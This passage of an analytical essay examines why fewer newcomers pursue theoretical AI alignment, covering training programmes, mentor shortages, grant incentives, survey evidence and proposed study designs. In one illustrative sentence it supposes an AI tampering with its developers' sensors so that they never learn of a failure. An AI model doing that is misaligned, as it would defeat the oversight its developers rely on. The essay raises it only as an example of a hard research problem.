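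### What happened when places reopened

If many newcomers wanted to do theory but had nowhere to go, new programmes should have filled quickly and turned many people away. Iliad's programmes offer the best test. ILIAD, its conference on mathematical alignment research, first met in August 2024, two months after MIRI's team left, and drew about 120 people. ILIAD's *Announcing* (2026) gives a target of 150 to 200 for the third meeting. Established researchers attend too, so these numbers show that a community of some size exists, but not how many of its members are newcomers.

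Iliad then ran a pilot research residency with PIBBSS and, as described in *Announcing: Iliad Intensive + Iliad Fellowship*, turned it into two programmes. The Intensive is about a month of full-time teaching for people with strong mathematics. The Fellowship is about three months of research under a mentor. An organiser gave figures for the first Intensive, in April 2026, which can be compared with those for MATS:

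| Programme | Applicants | Places | Applicants per place |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2023–24, all subjects | 429 | 63 | 6.8 |
| MATS, summer 2026, all subjects | 2,203 | 126 offers | 17.5 |
| Iliad Intensive, April 2026 | 40 | 16 | 2.5 |

The Intensive filled its places, but it had far fewer applicants per place than MATS and wasn't extremely selective. The organiser told someone with undergraduate calculus and probability, plus self-taught linear algebra and analysis, that they would probably have got in. If hundreds of frustrated theorists had been waiting, a month of teaching with travel and housing paid should have attracted more than 40 of them.

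The comparison is a little unfair to Iliad, because MATS was well known by 2026, while the Intensive was new and closed applications only weeks before it began. Forty people is also a lot compared with the eight agent foundations researchers in the 2025 head-count.

Demand seems to have grown during the year. *Announcing: Iliad's Fall 2026 Programs* lists four more Intensives between August and November, bringing the 2026 total to six, including those in April and June. Together they would offer 96 places if each took 16 people, or 180 if each took 30, the size Iliad hoped to reach. Iliad (2026) then added three more Fellowship cohorts, citing the number and quality of its applicants. It also argued that short timelines made it urgent to bring people in, although others treat short timelines as a reason to avoid theory. Iliad must have expected to find mentors for these cohorts within months,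 which suggests the shortage was no longer severe for mathematical alignment as a whole.

The shortage may still have been severe for agent foundations. The Iliad course materials devote one of about 20 day-long modules to Löb's theorem, logical induction and decision theory, and cover AIXI in another. Each module is about six and a half hours of learning, several times what BlueDot's participants got on the subject in 2022. But many applicants may have come for singular learning theory or interpretability instead.

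AFFINE's month-long seminar, held in the Czech Republic in spring 2026, was closer to agent foundations. The organisers had planned it for March, or later if they could not raise enough money in time. AFFINE's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* put the minimum funding needed at $179,520. The signs of demand are mixed. AFFINE extended the application deadline to 22 March in *Apply to Seminar to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment*, which could mean that too few good applicants had come forward. But it later reported an influx of applications and opened an online version for people it could not host.

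Thirty people took part, and AFFINE lists 19 mentors, some of whom came only briefly or spoke remotely. Even so, the organisers concluded that there were too few good mentors for the usual mentoring arrangement to grow. They also thought that following a mentor discouraged the independence theorists need. Participants used an app to list topics they could explain, then taught each other, which the organisers say accounted for most of the learning.

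This seminar is the best evidence against the idea that theory depends on mentors. If newcomers can learn mostly from each other, a few experts can support many more of them. Participants gave an average of 9.1 out of 10 for how strongly they would recommend the seminar. But the organisers chose not to ask for research results, so nobody can yet tell whether peer teaching produces good theorists or mainly good conversations. Some participants wanted careers in governance or public communication, so fewer than 30 were looking for a place in theory.

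Smaller groups have opened other routes. One mentor in PIBBSS's 2026 summer fellowship offered projects on learning-theoretic alignment that could lead to a paid fellowship at CORAL. Altair, a former MATS fellow who also spent time at MIRI, leads Dovetail, whose researchers have included an undergraduate and a master's student. Newcomers could therefore still get into agent foundations, but without counts of applicants we can't tell how many others wanted to.

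The strongest evidence of unmet demand comes from MATS, where fewer than half of the Theory applicants whom mentors ranked in summer 2026 received an offer. Even a small increase in places could have brought in more people open to theory.

### Which came first, fewer mentors or less interest?

Mentors were once newcomers. If fewer people took up agent foundations in earlier years, fewer would be available to mentor later, and falling interest would have caused the shortage.

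Newcomers' loss of interest is unlikely to have caused the first drop in mentors. Between late 2022 and early 2024, MATS went from three mentors who clearly worked on agent foundations to one. All three were already established, and newcomers who lost interest in 2021 or 2022 would not have been ready to replace them by early 2024 even if they had stayed interested. MIRI's team also ended because its leaders decided to end it, not because it failed to recruit.

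Low demand could still have led MATS to invite fewer theorists as mentors. But MATS chose mentors before fellows, and applicants' demand for each mentor was not among the six considerations it listed. Those included the research's likely effect on catastrophic risk and the opinions of trusted experts. MATS also gave weight to research that might start a new paradigm if one were needed, which should have helped agent foundations. If the experts had come to doubt agent foundations because of deep learning or short timelines, the lack of mentors would be one way those doubts reached newcomers.

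MATS's acceptance rate for Kosoy could help settle the matter. A low rate would suggest that many people wanted to do agent foundations and could not, and a high rate that few had applied. But MATS published only the range across mentors, which was 2.6% to 33% in winter 2023–24.

Over a longer period the shortage can feed itself. That winter each mentor had an average of 63 / 23 ≈ 2.7 fellows. Suppose that two agent foundations mentors leave and nobody replaces them for four cohorts, and that one fellow in ten eventually becomes a mentor:

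2 mentors × 2.7 fellows × 4 cohorts ≈ 22 fellows

22 fellows × 1/10 ≈ 2 future mentors

So if the field lost two mentors, it would lose about two more some years later, even if newcomers' interest never changed. The one-in-ten figure is a guess, but Altair's path from MATS fellow to head of a research group shows that the process does happen.

MATS told applicants for winter 2023–24 that its ideal candidate knew as much about AI safety as someone who had completed the alignment course that BlueDot by then ran. After BlueDot dropped agent foundations from the course, a newcomer could meet that standard without having heard of the subject. But if BlueDot had kept it in 2024, many of the extra people who became interested would have competed for the same one or two mentors at MATS.

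## The case that grants and publication favoured quicker work

A newcomer to theory usually has to apply for a grant after a few months with a mentor, which is too soon to expect them to have solved anything difficult. Someone who spent the same months on experiments usually has results to put in the application. If funders favour applicants with results, the number of working theorists can fall even if just as many newcomers want to do theory.

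### Alice, Bob and Carol

John Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, illustrates this with two imaginary computer science graduates. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when nobody can check the report. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends his months on debate. He gets some small results and feels he is making progress, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks Bob has done nothing to solve the problems that matter most, but that is very hard to measure, and Bob's results are easy to see.

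Wentworth calls this "streetlighting", after the drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. It can happen without anyone starting out less interested in hard problems. Alice was as keen as Bob, and a thousand more people like her could arrive every year and leave in the same way.

Theorists work on both of these subjects, so the story contrasts hard problems with easy ones, not theory with experiments. Wentworth also says that people other than theorists can make progress on the hard problems. The model applies to theory only where theory takes longer to produce something a funder can see. Agent foundations probably takes longer, but a theorist who proves results about debate may be more like Bob.

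Companies can select research in a similar way. Wentworth imagines a chief executive who wants to build AGI first but also needs a safety strategy. One adviser thinks alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing, and another has views that the executive can stretch to allow it. The executive adopts the second adviser's views, and the company's safety jobs would presumably follow those views.

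Wentworth's explanation includes both selection and newcomers' tendency to "flinch" from hard problems before any funder is involved. Carol, another imaginary newcomer, notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors its developers rely on, so that they would never learn of a failure. She wonders for a few seconds whether they could manage without trustworthy sensors, sees no way to begin, and returns to something easier. Afterwards, she may justify this by deciding that the easier problem is a useful step or that future AIs will solve the rest, but most often she doesn't think about it because the people around her treat her work as useful.

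Wentworth mainly blames recruitment. Student clubs linked to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, had been the main route into alignment. Wentworth thought that seeing how to approach the hard problems took roughly a physics postdoc's background, which the clubs' typical science and engineering undergraduates lacked. Wentworth later explained that physicists know many mathematical tools and can often borrow one from a problem that looks similar. Wentworth had tried training people instead, and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. If so, half an hour on agent foundations in BlueDot's course could have produced few theorists, though a physicist could still have learned from it that the subject existed.

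### How much selection could do

Suppose that 100 newcomers split evenly between theory and experiments. Each year, 40% of the theorists and 80% of the experimenters get their funding renewed, and the others leave:

| | Theory | Experiments | Theory's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| After one year | 20 | 40 | 33% |
| After two years | 8 | 32 | 20% |
| After three years | About 3 | About 26 | 11% |

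These rates are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If funders renewed grants for 60% of the theorists, theorists would still make up 36% of the remaining researchers after two years.

Following a single group also exaggerates the effect, because new people keep arriving. If 100 newcomers came every year with the same even split, the numbers at the start of each year would settle at:

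Theory: 50 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 83 people

Experiments: 50 / (1 − 0.8) = 250 people

Theorists would then make up 25% of the field, but 44% (70 out of 160) of people starting their first or second year. Selection at these rates therefore changes the mix of established researchers much more than the mix of newcomers.

It also gives theory the same share every year. Unequal renewal rates can explain why the field has little theory, but they can explain a fall since 2021 only if the gap between them widened. Language models could have widened it by giving experimenters much more to show after six months. Deep learning would then be the underlying cause, and grants would be one of the ways it affected people's careers.

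Selection through grants and publication could still reduce newcomers' stated interest indirectly. Someone who hears that Alice lost her funding may not tick Theory on an application, and fewer theorists would stay long enough to become mentors.

Some researchers who replied to Wentworth's essay described this pressure from experience. One thought almost all junior researchers had an incentive to chase papers for longer than they should, because a good paper helps them get later positions and short grants require visible progress. This researcher had stopped chasing papers, was much happier, and would have stopped sooner without those grants. Another had spent months at a time on the hard problems, alone and unfunded, and had burned out every time. A commenter who defended MATS agreed that fellows shouldn't have to write competitive grant applications so early, and wanted some of them to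 have one or two years without a six-month deadline.

### Replies to Wentworth

One reviewer, who thought the essay did more harm than good, argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is a correct preference for problems that people can solve. The drunk may even be right. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the keys are under the streetlight, where he would certainly find them, and an 80% chance that they are in the park, where he would have one chance in twenty:

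Streetlight: 0.20 × 1 = 20%

Park: 0.80 × 0.05 = 4%

A man looking for lost keys should start under the streetlight, where searching is easiest, but go to the park if other people have already searched under the light. A theorist argued similarly that experimental alignment work is valuable, but so many people do it that an extra researcher now adds more by working on theory. Wentworth accepts that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones, so we can't conclude from the selection model alone that Bob has chosen badly.

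Leo Gao, another researcher, replied that most work in any field is poor and that a few people do good work anyway. Wentworth answered that the trouble with alignment was that the poor work also attracted the most followers. Gao thought this had been true of AI research too. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and hardly anyone noticed an early paper on how performance improves with scale, yet both turned out to be important. Wentworth then agreed that interpretability might be on track to handle the central problems if the field had about ten times as much time. That is a large concession, since interpretability is mostly empirical.

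The claim about recruitment fits MATS badly, because MATS did not draw mainly on student groups. A commenter reported that only about 20% of fellows in its last four or so programmes were undergraduates and about half were working professionals. AI Safety Fundamentals courses ranked third among the main sources of applicants and student groups sixth, so the syllabus reached more future applicants than the student groups did. These figures don't show how many of the professionals knew as much mathematics as a physicist.

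Readers also disagreed about whether newcomers flinch from hard problems. One doubted it, because people in the field get credit for pointing out new difficulties. Another was sure they do, having heard researchers say openly that the real problems were too hard and that they needed to earn a living. That sounds more like a sensible decision about income than a reflex, which would make it a funding problem. Someone who teaches problem-solving had noticed that people fall silent when they meet a hard problem, but thought this was when they were really thinking.

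The most serious objection is that theory gets too little feedback from reality. One critic compared agent foundations to string theory, which physicists have struggled to test. A researcher in agent foundations replied that the aim was a theory with testable predictions about current and near-future systems, and the critic asked for examples. Another commenter pointed out that theorists don't agree on which problems are the hard ones, and thought that persisting with the wrong problem had set alignment back about as much as streetlighting, or choosing problems because they are easy to work on. If so, funders were right to stop paying some of the people who had no results.

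Others thought that such work needs people who are willing to stay confused for a long time, as Einstein did for about ten years. But three years in, a funder could hardly tell someone like Einstein from someone who was lost, and Alice can't always tell either. One reader thought that the objections to eliciting latent knowledge and to debate were not strong enough to rule out either approach, and that people often fail because they stop at the first obstacle.

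These replies weaken Wentworth's judgement of the field more than they weaken the selection model. Even if funders were right to prefer Bob, their preference would still have reduced the number of theorists.

### What funders have paid for

Philanthropists have funded some theory, mostly about neural networks. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. In January 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended grants of $1,557,000 to Timaeus, the singular learning theory group, according to Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses*. That is about two-thirds of the $2,321,550 recommended to extend a whole MATS cohort's projects, whatever their subject, according to Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses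 (2025)*.

Open Philanthropy's main offer that year, *A Call for AI Safety Research*, leaned towards experiments. It began with the rapid release of more capable systems and the possibility of human-level AI within a decade. According to Granted AI, a grant-listing service, the programme offered about $40 million for 21 research directions. They included jailbreaks, deceptive behaviour and interpretability, as well as theoretical work on inductive biases, the tendencies that make a network learn one solution instead of another.

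Theorists in neighbouring subjects could get smaller grants. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave Ariel Procaccia at Harvard $233,264 for 2024–2025 to study how an AI system could serve a group of people with different preferences. But none of these grants went to agent foundations, and Demski was looking for a salary in mid-2024.

The UK government has been much more generous to theory. UK AISI launched a fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025 and said it had deliberately chosen areas that the AI safety community underrated. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* puts the most theoretical subjects first. According to My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project*, the list begins with information theory and cryptography, computational complexity, economic and game theory, probabilistic methods and learning theory. In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, Irving (2025) told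 users of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, that a core theme was to bring more theorists into safety, including people who had never worked on it.

More than 800 applications arrived, and UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the total funding at £27 million. Several of the winning projects are clearly theoretical:

- Ben Van Roy will build a general mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*.
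- Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues will apply the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI, including what an AI system should remember or forget.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli will test a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which should make its results easier to predict.

If a third of the money went to theory, that would be £9 million, roughly what Open Philanthropy spent on all technical alignment and oversight in 2024. UK AISI also invited work on agent foundations, asking for a version of Kosoy's work on idealised learning agents that could apply to AI running on real hardware.

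This money came too late to affect newcomers between 2021 and 2024, and it is not an obvious source of income for someone like Alice. The grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and the projects above belong to established academics, though a professor could use a grant to employ a student for several years. UK AISI, theory's largest recent funder, first planned another round for summer 2026 but later said in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme that year was unlikely, which leaves newcomers little to plan around.

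### Papers as evidence of success

Publication can work against slow research even when a funder doesn't object to theory. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) cites evidence that European Research Council grants penalised high-risk research, and that a Swiss programme gave lower ratings to scientists whose work was more novel. It also notes that risky research tends to produce fewer papers, which counts against researchers when employers evaluate them.

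MATS surveyed its former fellows in 2025. Of the 106 respondents whose cohort it could identify, 68 (64%) reported publishing something since the programme and 35 (33%) reported having a paper at a top-tier conference. The true rates are probably lower, because successful fellows were more likely to reply. When asked how MATS had helped them, 32 respondents named research or technical skill and 30 named a stronger résumé.

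Papers are a reasonable measure of what MATS fellows achieve, but a theorist who has spent a year discovering that a definition doesn't work may have no paper. MATS gives publication results by cohort, not by track, so they don't show whether theorists publish less. Theory about neural networks may do well by this measure, since machine learning conferences accept it, while much of agent foundations research first appears as forum posts.

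Surveys of the field have a similar bias. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) tries to include early work that is hard to describe, but says that it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems". A newcomer who used it to choose a subject would see more work like Bob's than like Alice's. One reader of Wentworth's essay suggested that people should publish their failures, which would give Alice something to show for her months of work.

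### How easily money changes what people study

Grants could also reduce theory by persuading theorists to work on something else, though evidence from medicine suggests that this is expensive. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied calls for proposals in which the US National Institutes of Health set aside money for narrow topics. Myers looked at how closely each call matched scientists' earlier publications and whether they applied, then calculated how much extra money would make up for a less familiar topic.

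Scientists needed about four times as much expected funding to change their research direction by one standard deviation. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes an early version of the study, which put this at an extra $1 million a year. A one-standard-deviation change is small. In an example from the appendix, a virologist who has tested a Zika vaccine on monkeys moves to a DNA vaccine for a monkey immunodeficiency virus instead of a dengue vaccine trial, which would have been closer to the earlier work. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) found that winning a grant for a targeted topic changed what scientists published, but that the effect faded after four to five years.

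If alignment researchers are similar, a grant would rarely turn an established agent foundations researcher into an experimenter. Money could more plausibly change the field by affecting who stays and who leaves.

Newcomers are different because they have few publications to build on and no laboratory to re-equip. A small grant might easily decide which subject they try first, and the costs that Myers measured would then make it harder for them to return to theory. A mathematician who spends two years on language models because that is where the grants are would give up many of the skills, colleagues and publications gained there by going back. A brief shortage of money for theory could therefore keep people away from it long after funders corrected the shortage.

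Losing money may influence people more than the offer of extra money does. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) found that many American scientists switched topics when political tensions threatened their funding, and that junior scientists faced harder choices because they had less money to fall back on. Alice is in much the same position when her first grant ends.

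### Whether AI mathematics helps

AI systems can now prove hard theorems, including the geometry result that Resolution's founders cite as a reason for optimism. If an AI could prove a useful theorem for Alice every few months, she would have something to show funders, and theory might no longer be slower than other work.

Theorists were less impressed in the spring. In *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a discussion that began in March 2026, a theorist (apparently Wentworth) who works with David Lorell said language models were most useful for finding known results. The models could sometimes complete a technical proof that needed no new idea, but their attempts at novel theory almost always made no sense. They had, however, made the pair's coding dramatically faster. Asked later about newer models, the theorist saw improvements in the same tasks but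 was undecided about the rest. Models have become much better at mathematics since March, so the original answer may be out of date.

Faster proofs won't necessarily close the gap with experiments. Suppose that a ten-year theory project consists of seven years finding the right definitions and three years proving things, while a two-year experiment is half coding. An AI that makes both proofs and coding ten times faster gives:

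Theory: 7 + 0.3 = 7.3 years

Experiment: 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 years

Theory gets quicker, but it now takes 6.6 times as long as the experiment, up from five. The gap would narrow only if AI helped find the definitions.

AI can already help a newcomer finish a theoretical project. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026) came out of a MATS extension project mentored by Ngo. It treats a person as several players, such as a present and a future self, who can settle into a bad outcome together, and its author developed the mathematics "with substantial AI assistance". The post gives a fellow a visible theoretical result early on. But if AI makes correct theorems easy to produce, funders will learn less from seeing one, and theorists could end up streetlighting too, by proving whatever is easy to prove with AI.

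Some newcomers may also wonder why alignment needs another mathematician if AI can write proofs, but there is little evidence yet of people giving up theory for this reason. The person who started the March discussion worried instead that theory would be too slow for short timelines and that warning politicians and the public mattered more, but still thought an AI-assisted attempt at theory was worth making. Fear of being replaced wouldn't clearly favour experiments either, since AI can write code too.

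The kind of newcomer who does well in theoretical alignment could change. If AI gives everyone similar help with mathematics, mentors like Demski, who look for both mathematical and philosophical skill, will have to choose mostly for philosophical skill. This would help someone who asks good questions but can't prove much alone, and make a mathematics degree a weaker reason to choose theory.

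## Which observations could tell the explanations apart

Counting newcomers doesn't distinguish those who gave up theory for lack of money from those who never heard of it. But the four explanations lead to different predictions about other things, such as what happened to people who never took a course. The table shows what each predicts if it alone explains the fall in interest. Brackets mark the cells for which there is some evidence.

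| Observation | Course content | Deep learning and short timelines | Too few mentors and posts | Grants and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest before the removal | Steady until courses cut the subject | Already falling (weak evidence for) | Steady, but fewer people doing theory (evidence on mentors only) | Steady, but fewer people doing theory |
| Interest among newcomers who never took a course | No fall | Falls just as much | Steady, but few find places | Steady, but few stay |
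| Choices in groups that kept the subject | More graduates choose theory than elsewhere | Fall there too | Many choose theory, few find places | Many choose theory, few stay |
| Applications when theory places open | Few, because few know the subject (mixed) | Few, mostly for theory about neural networks (mixed) | Many for each place (mixed) | Many, if the money lasts for years |
| How long people who start in theory stay | As long as before | Until experiments look better | Until their mentor or employer leaves (weak evidence against) | Until a short grant ends (anecdotes) |

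The most useful test would compare newcomers who took a course with similar people who didn't. If courses caused the fall, interest should have dropped only among those who took one. If deep learning and short timelines caused it, interest should have dropped in both groups. If the problem was a shortage of mentors, positions or grants, interest should have held up in both. Application numbers are less useful, because people don't apply to study agent foundations if they have never heard of it or if they think it is obsolete.

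### What researchers say drew them in

A survey could ask alignment researchers what first drew them to their particular research topic, but no published survey seems to have done so. The closest ones asked what led people into the field, or what they now think of different kinds of research.

In 2023 Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, asked 329 people to name the four biggest influences on their careers. Asya reports in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* that 82 named a university group, 37 named the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and 5 named the online version of AGI Safety Fundamentals. The gap between Yudkowsky's writing and the course fits the objection that people likely to become theorists find the subject by themselves. But the figure for the course is probably too low, because some university groups ran it, and people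 who took it there might well have answered "university group". Asya describes someone who entered the field through one such reading group at Harvard.

Two of Asya's other stories are about people who encountered theory and then did something else. Aric left a 2022 workshop convinced that AI safety mattered but less convinced that theory was the way forward. Ryan did research under John Wentworth at MATS and now helps to lead the programme. The lack of a theory week in a syllabus doesn't explain either choice. But Asya picked people doing work that Asya considered high-impact, so they may not be typical.

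An earlier survey, run by Open Philanthropy in 2020, shows how hard it is to tell from data about careers which subjects attracted people. It asked respondents what had most increased their expected positive impact on the world, compared with others from a similar background. Staff sorted 867 free-text answers by hand. When someone named a workshop that MIRI had run with a partner, staff gave each organisation half the credit. The totals therefore can't show whether the workshop attracted that person to theory or to AI safety in general. But respondents also wrote short accounts of how they got involved, and Open Philanthropy could reread these to see which subject each person first wanted to work on.

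All such answers depend on memory and leave out people who quit. Nonlinear warned about this problem when it published interviews about people's paths into AI safety research. A theorist who ran out of money and became a programmer would probably not appear in any of these sources.

In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) report a survey of about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all recruited through the forum LessWrong. Respondents were most excited about interpretability and tests of AI models, and least excited about theoretical approaches. The survey ran in spring 2024, within weeks of the start of BlueDot's first course without agent foundations, so the removal can't explain the result. About 60% of respondents had been involved for less than two years, so many were newcomers. This is the best available evidence that interest in theory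 was low before the removal. It doesn't show that interest had been falling, and earlier cuts to the syllabus could have contributed to the low interest.

Most respondents did not expect AGI within five years, although they thought their colleagues did. Extremely short timelines were therefore probably not the main reason they ranked theory last, but even ten years might seem too short for theoretical work. Berg and colleagues suspected that researchers preferred subjects where they could make quick, measurable and prestigious progress. That would support the explanation based on grants and publication, but it is a guess from a company that favours neglected approaches. The anonymised answers are public, so anyone could check whether recent arrivals liked theory less than the 50 or so people who had been involved for longer.

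Two older surveys offer smaller clues. According to *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, only 2 of 61 respondents to a survey about AGI Safety Fundamentals planned to look for funding next. Most wanted a job, an internship or a fellowship, so if money influenced their choice of subject at that point, it was probably through employers and fellowships. An organiser of the other survey, run by AI Safety Support in early 2021, later recalled that somewhere between 20% and 70% of respondents had asked for help that already existed without their knowing. Even 20% would suggest that newcomers often miss things nobody points out to them, as the course explanation assumes.

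### Records that could fill the gaps

MATS already has data on newcomers who never took a course. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* explains that the summer 2026 form asked applicants whether they had taken a structured course. A fault in the form made many people's answers about which course they took unreliable, but it didn't affect the original question. MATS could compare how often applicants who had and hadn't taken a course ticked Theory. If half of the 2,203 applicants had taken one, the comparison would probably detect a gap of 5.5 percentage points or more. People who skip courses may differ in other ways, so a gap wouldn't prove that courses caused it.

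MATS can also identify people who apply more than once. If many of them applied first to theory streams and later to empirical ones, the decline came at least partly from individuals changing direction. If most of them switched after theory streams turned them down, the most likely reason would be a shortage of places. MATS's survey of former fellows is less suitable for measuring how long theorists stay, because successful fellows were more likely to answer it.

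Published work goes back further. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, used software to sort papers and Alignment Forum posts into five clusters by the similarity of their titles and abstracts. The largest cluster, "alignment foundations", contained 988 of the 3,201 items. Its five most prolific authors account for up to 444 of these, so the total could drop sharply if one of them stopped writing, even if newcomers were as interested as ever. Counting only each author's first post would keep prolific authors from skewing the total, but someone would have to extend the data beyond 2022, and newcomers who publish posts may be unusually keen on theory.

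### Comparing local groups

Studies like those at St. Gallen, West Point and the Maryland high schools can isolate a course's effect on its students, but they are less suited to showing how a discipline changes over decades, as students become teachers and the idea spreads to places that never changed their courses.

The best feasible study of past courses would compare local groups in four steps:

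1. Find groups that taught agent foundations in their introductory course in 2022, and record which of them later dropped it.
2. Choose one definition of entering theory, such as starting a theoretical project or post within two years, and apply it to every graduate without looking at the syllabus they had.
3. Calculate the share of graduates who entered theory in each set of groups, before and after the change.
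4. Subtract the change in the groups that kept the subject from the change in the groups that dropped it.

This method is called difference in differences. With invented figures, it looks like this:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that dropped agent foundations | 4% | 2% | −2 points |
| Groups that kept it | 5% | 4% | −1 point |
| Difference | | | −1 point |

Interest in theory fell by two points in the groups that dropped the subject. It also fell by one point in the groups that kept it, perhaps because of language models, so the syllabus accounts for only one point of the larger fall. The groups that kept the subject started a point higher, perhaps because they attracted more mathematicians, but subtracting one fall from the other removes that difference.

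The calculation assumes that both sets of groups would have changed equally if none had dropped theory. The main threat to this assumption is that groups choose their own syllabus. For example, if a group's only enthusiastic theorist graduates, its members may lose interest, and the next organiser may then drop the session. The loss of interest would look like an effect of the cut even though it came first. Figures from several earlier years would show whether the two sets of groups had been changing at the same rate, but they couldn't rule out another change that happened at the same time as the cut.

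Groups may also have dropped the subject in different years, or started to attract different people. Econometricians have studied both problems, and *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?* (2026) cites several of their papers. A harder problem is that most groups may have copied BlueDot. If only three or four kept agent foundations, one inspiring organiser could determine the result, even if the researchers traced many graduates.

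### Offering the session at random

Random assignment would solve the problem of groups choosing their own syllabus. BlueDot, or several local groups together, could randomly select half of their cohorts for a session on agent foundations and give the other half an equally long session on something else. They would ask all participants before and after the course which subjects they wanted to work on, and find out two years later what each person was doing.

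The same facilitators should teach both versions, because if the keenest ones taught all the agent foundations sessions, the trial would partly measure their enthusiasm. In *Freshmen Teachers and College Major Choice*, Karnani (2022) used the random assignment of courses at a large Chilean university to study how students chose between economics and business. The teacher of a student's first economics course may have accounted for 15–22% of the probability of choosing economics.

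The organisers should also check that the lottery is random. Fricke and colleagues were initially told that St. Gallen processed students in random order, but when they read the program's source code, they found that the order depended on when students had bid for places in discussion groups. This seems to have done no harm, since only one of 21 comparisons between students assigned to different fields showed a significant difference, about what chance would produce.

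A trial now could not show exactly what dropping theory from the courses did in 2024, because newcomers today can read about agent foundations in places such as MATS's website. It would also miss slower effects, such as graduates later teaching the subject. But it would measure the share of participants who change direction, which is currently only a guess of one in 200.

### How many graduates it would take

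Suppose that 4% of graduates enter theory when a course includes agent foundations, and 2% when it does not. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the study's power) and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. These standards correspond to 0.84 and 1.96 in the formula for the number of people needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.04 × 0.96 + 0.02 × 0.98] / (0.04 − 0.02)²

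n = 7.84 × 0.058 / 0.0004 ≈ 1,140

The trial therefore needs about 2,280 people in total. That is ambitious but plausible, since BlueDot trained 3,500 people across all its subjects in 2024. Patterson and colleagues studied 8,777 West Point students to measure an effect of similar size.

In practice the trial would need more people, because some would miss the session. If only 67% attended, as at the last taught session of BlueDot's June 2024 course, the difference between the two groups would shrink from 2 points to about 1.3, and each group would need almost 2,300 people. Members of a cohort also influence each other, which would raise the number further.

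Comparing local groups takes even more graduates, because chance affects all four percentages in the calculation. If theory's share stayed at 4% in the groups that kept the subject and fell from 4% to 2% in the others, researchers would need about 2,640 graduates for each percentage, or roughly 10,600 altogether. The local groups that taught agent foundations in 2022 may not have had that many graduates.

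Stated interest would be easier to measure. Detecting a fall from 30% to 20% in the share of participants who want to do theory takes only about 290 people in each group. A course could survey that many people within months, although many people who say they want to do theory will never do it.

BlueDot's follow-up of its 2022 course covered 342 people, less than a third of one group in the trial. If the share of theorists fell from 4% to 2%, or from about 14 people to about 7, a comparison of two cohorts that size would miss the drop about two times out of three. Only a gap larger than about 2.5 points would count as significant, so a comparison that did detect the drop would exaggerate it. The number of theorists in a single cohort is even weaker evidence of whether dropping agent foundations did harm, because there is nothing to compare it with.
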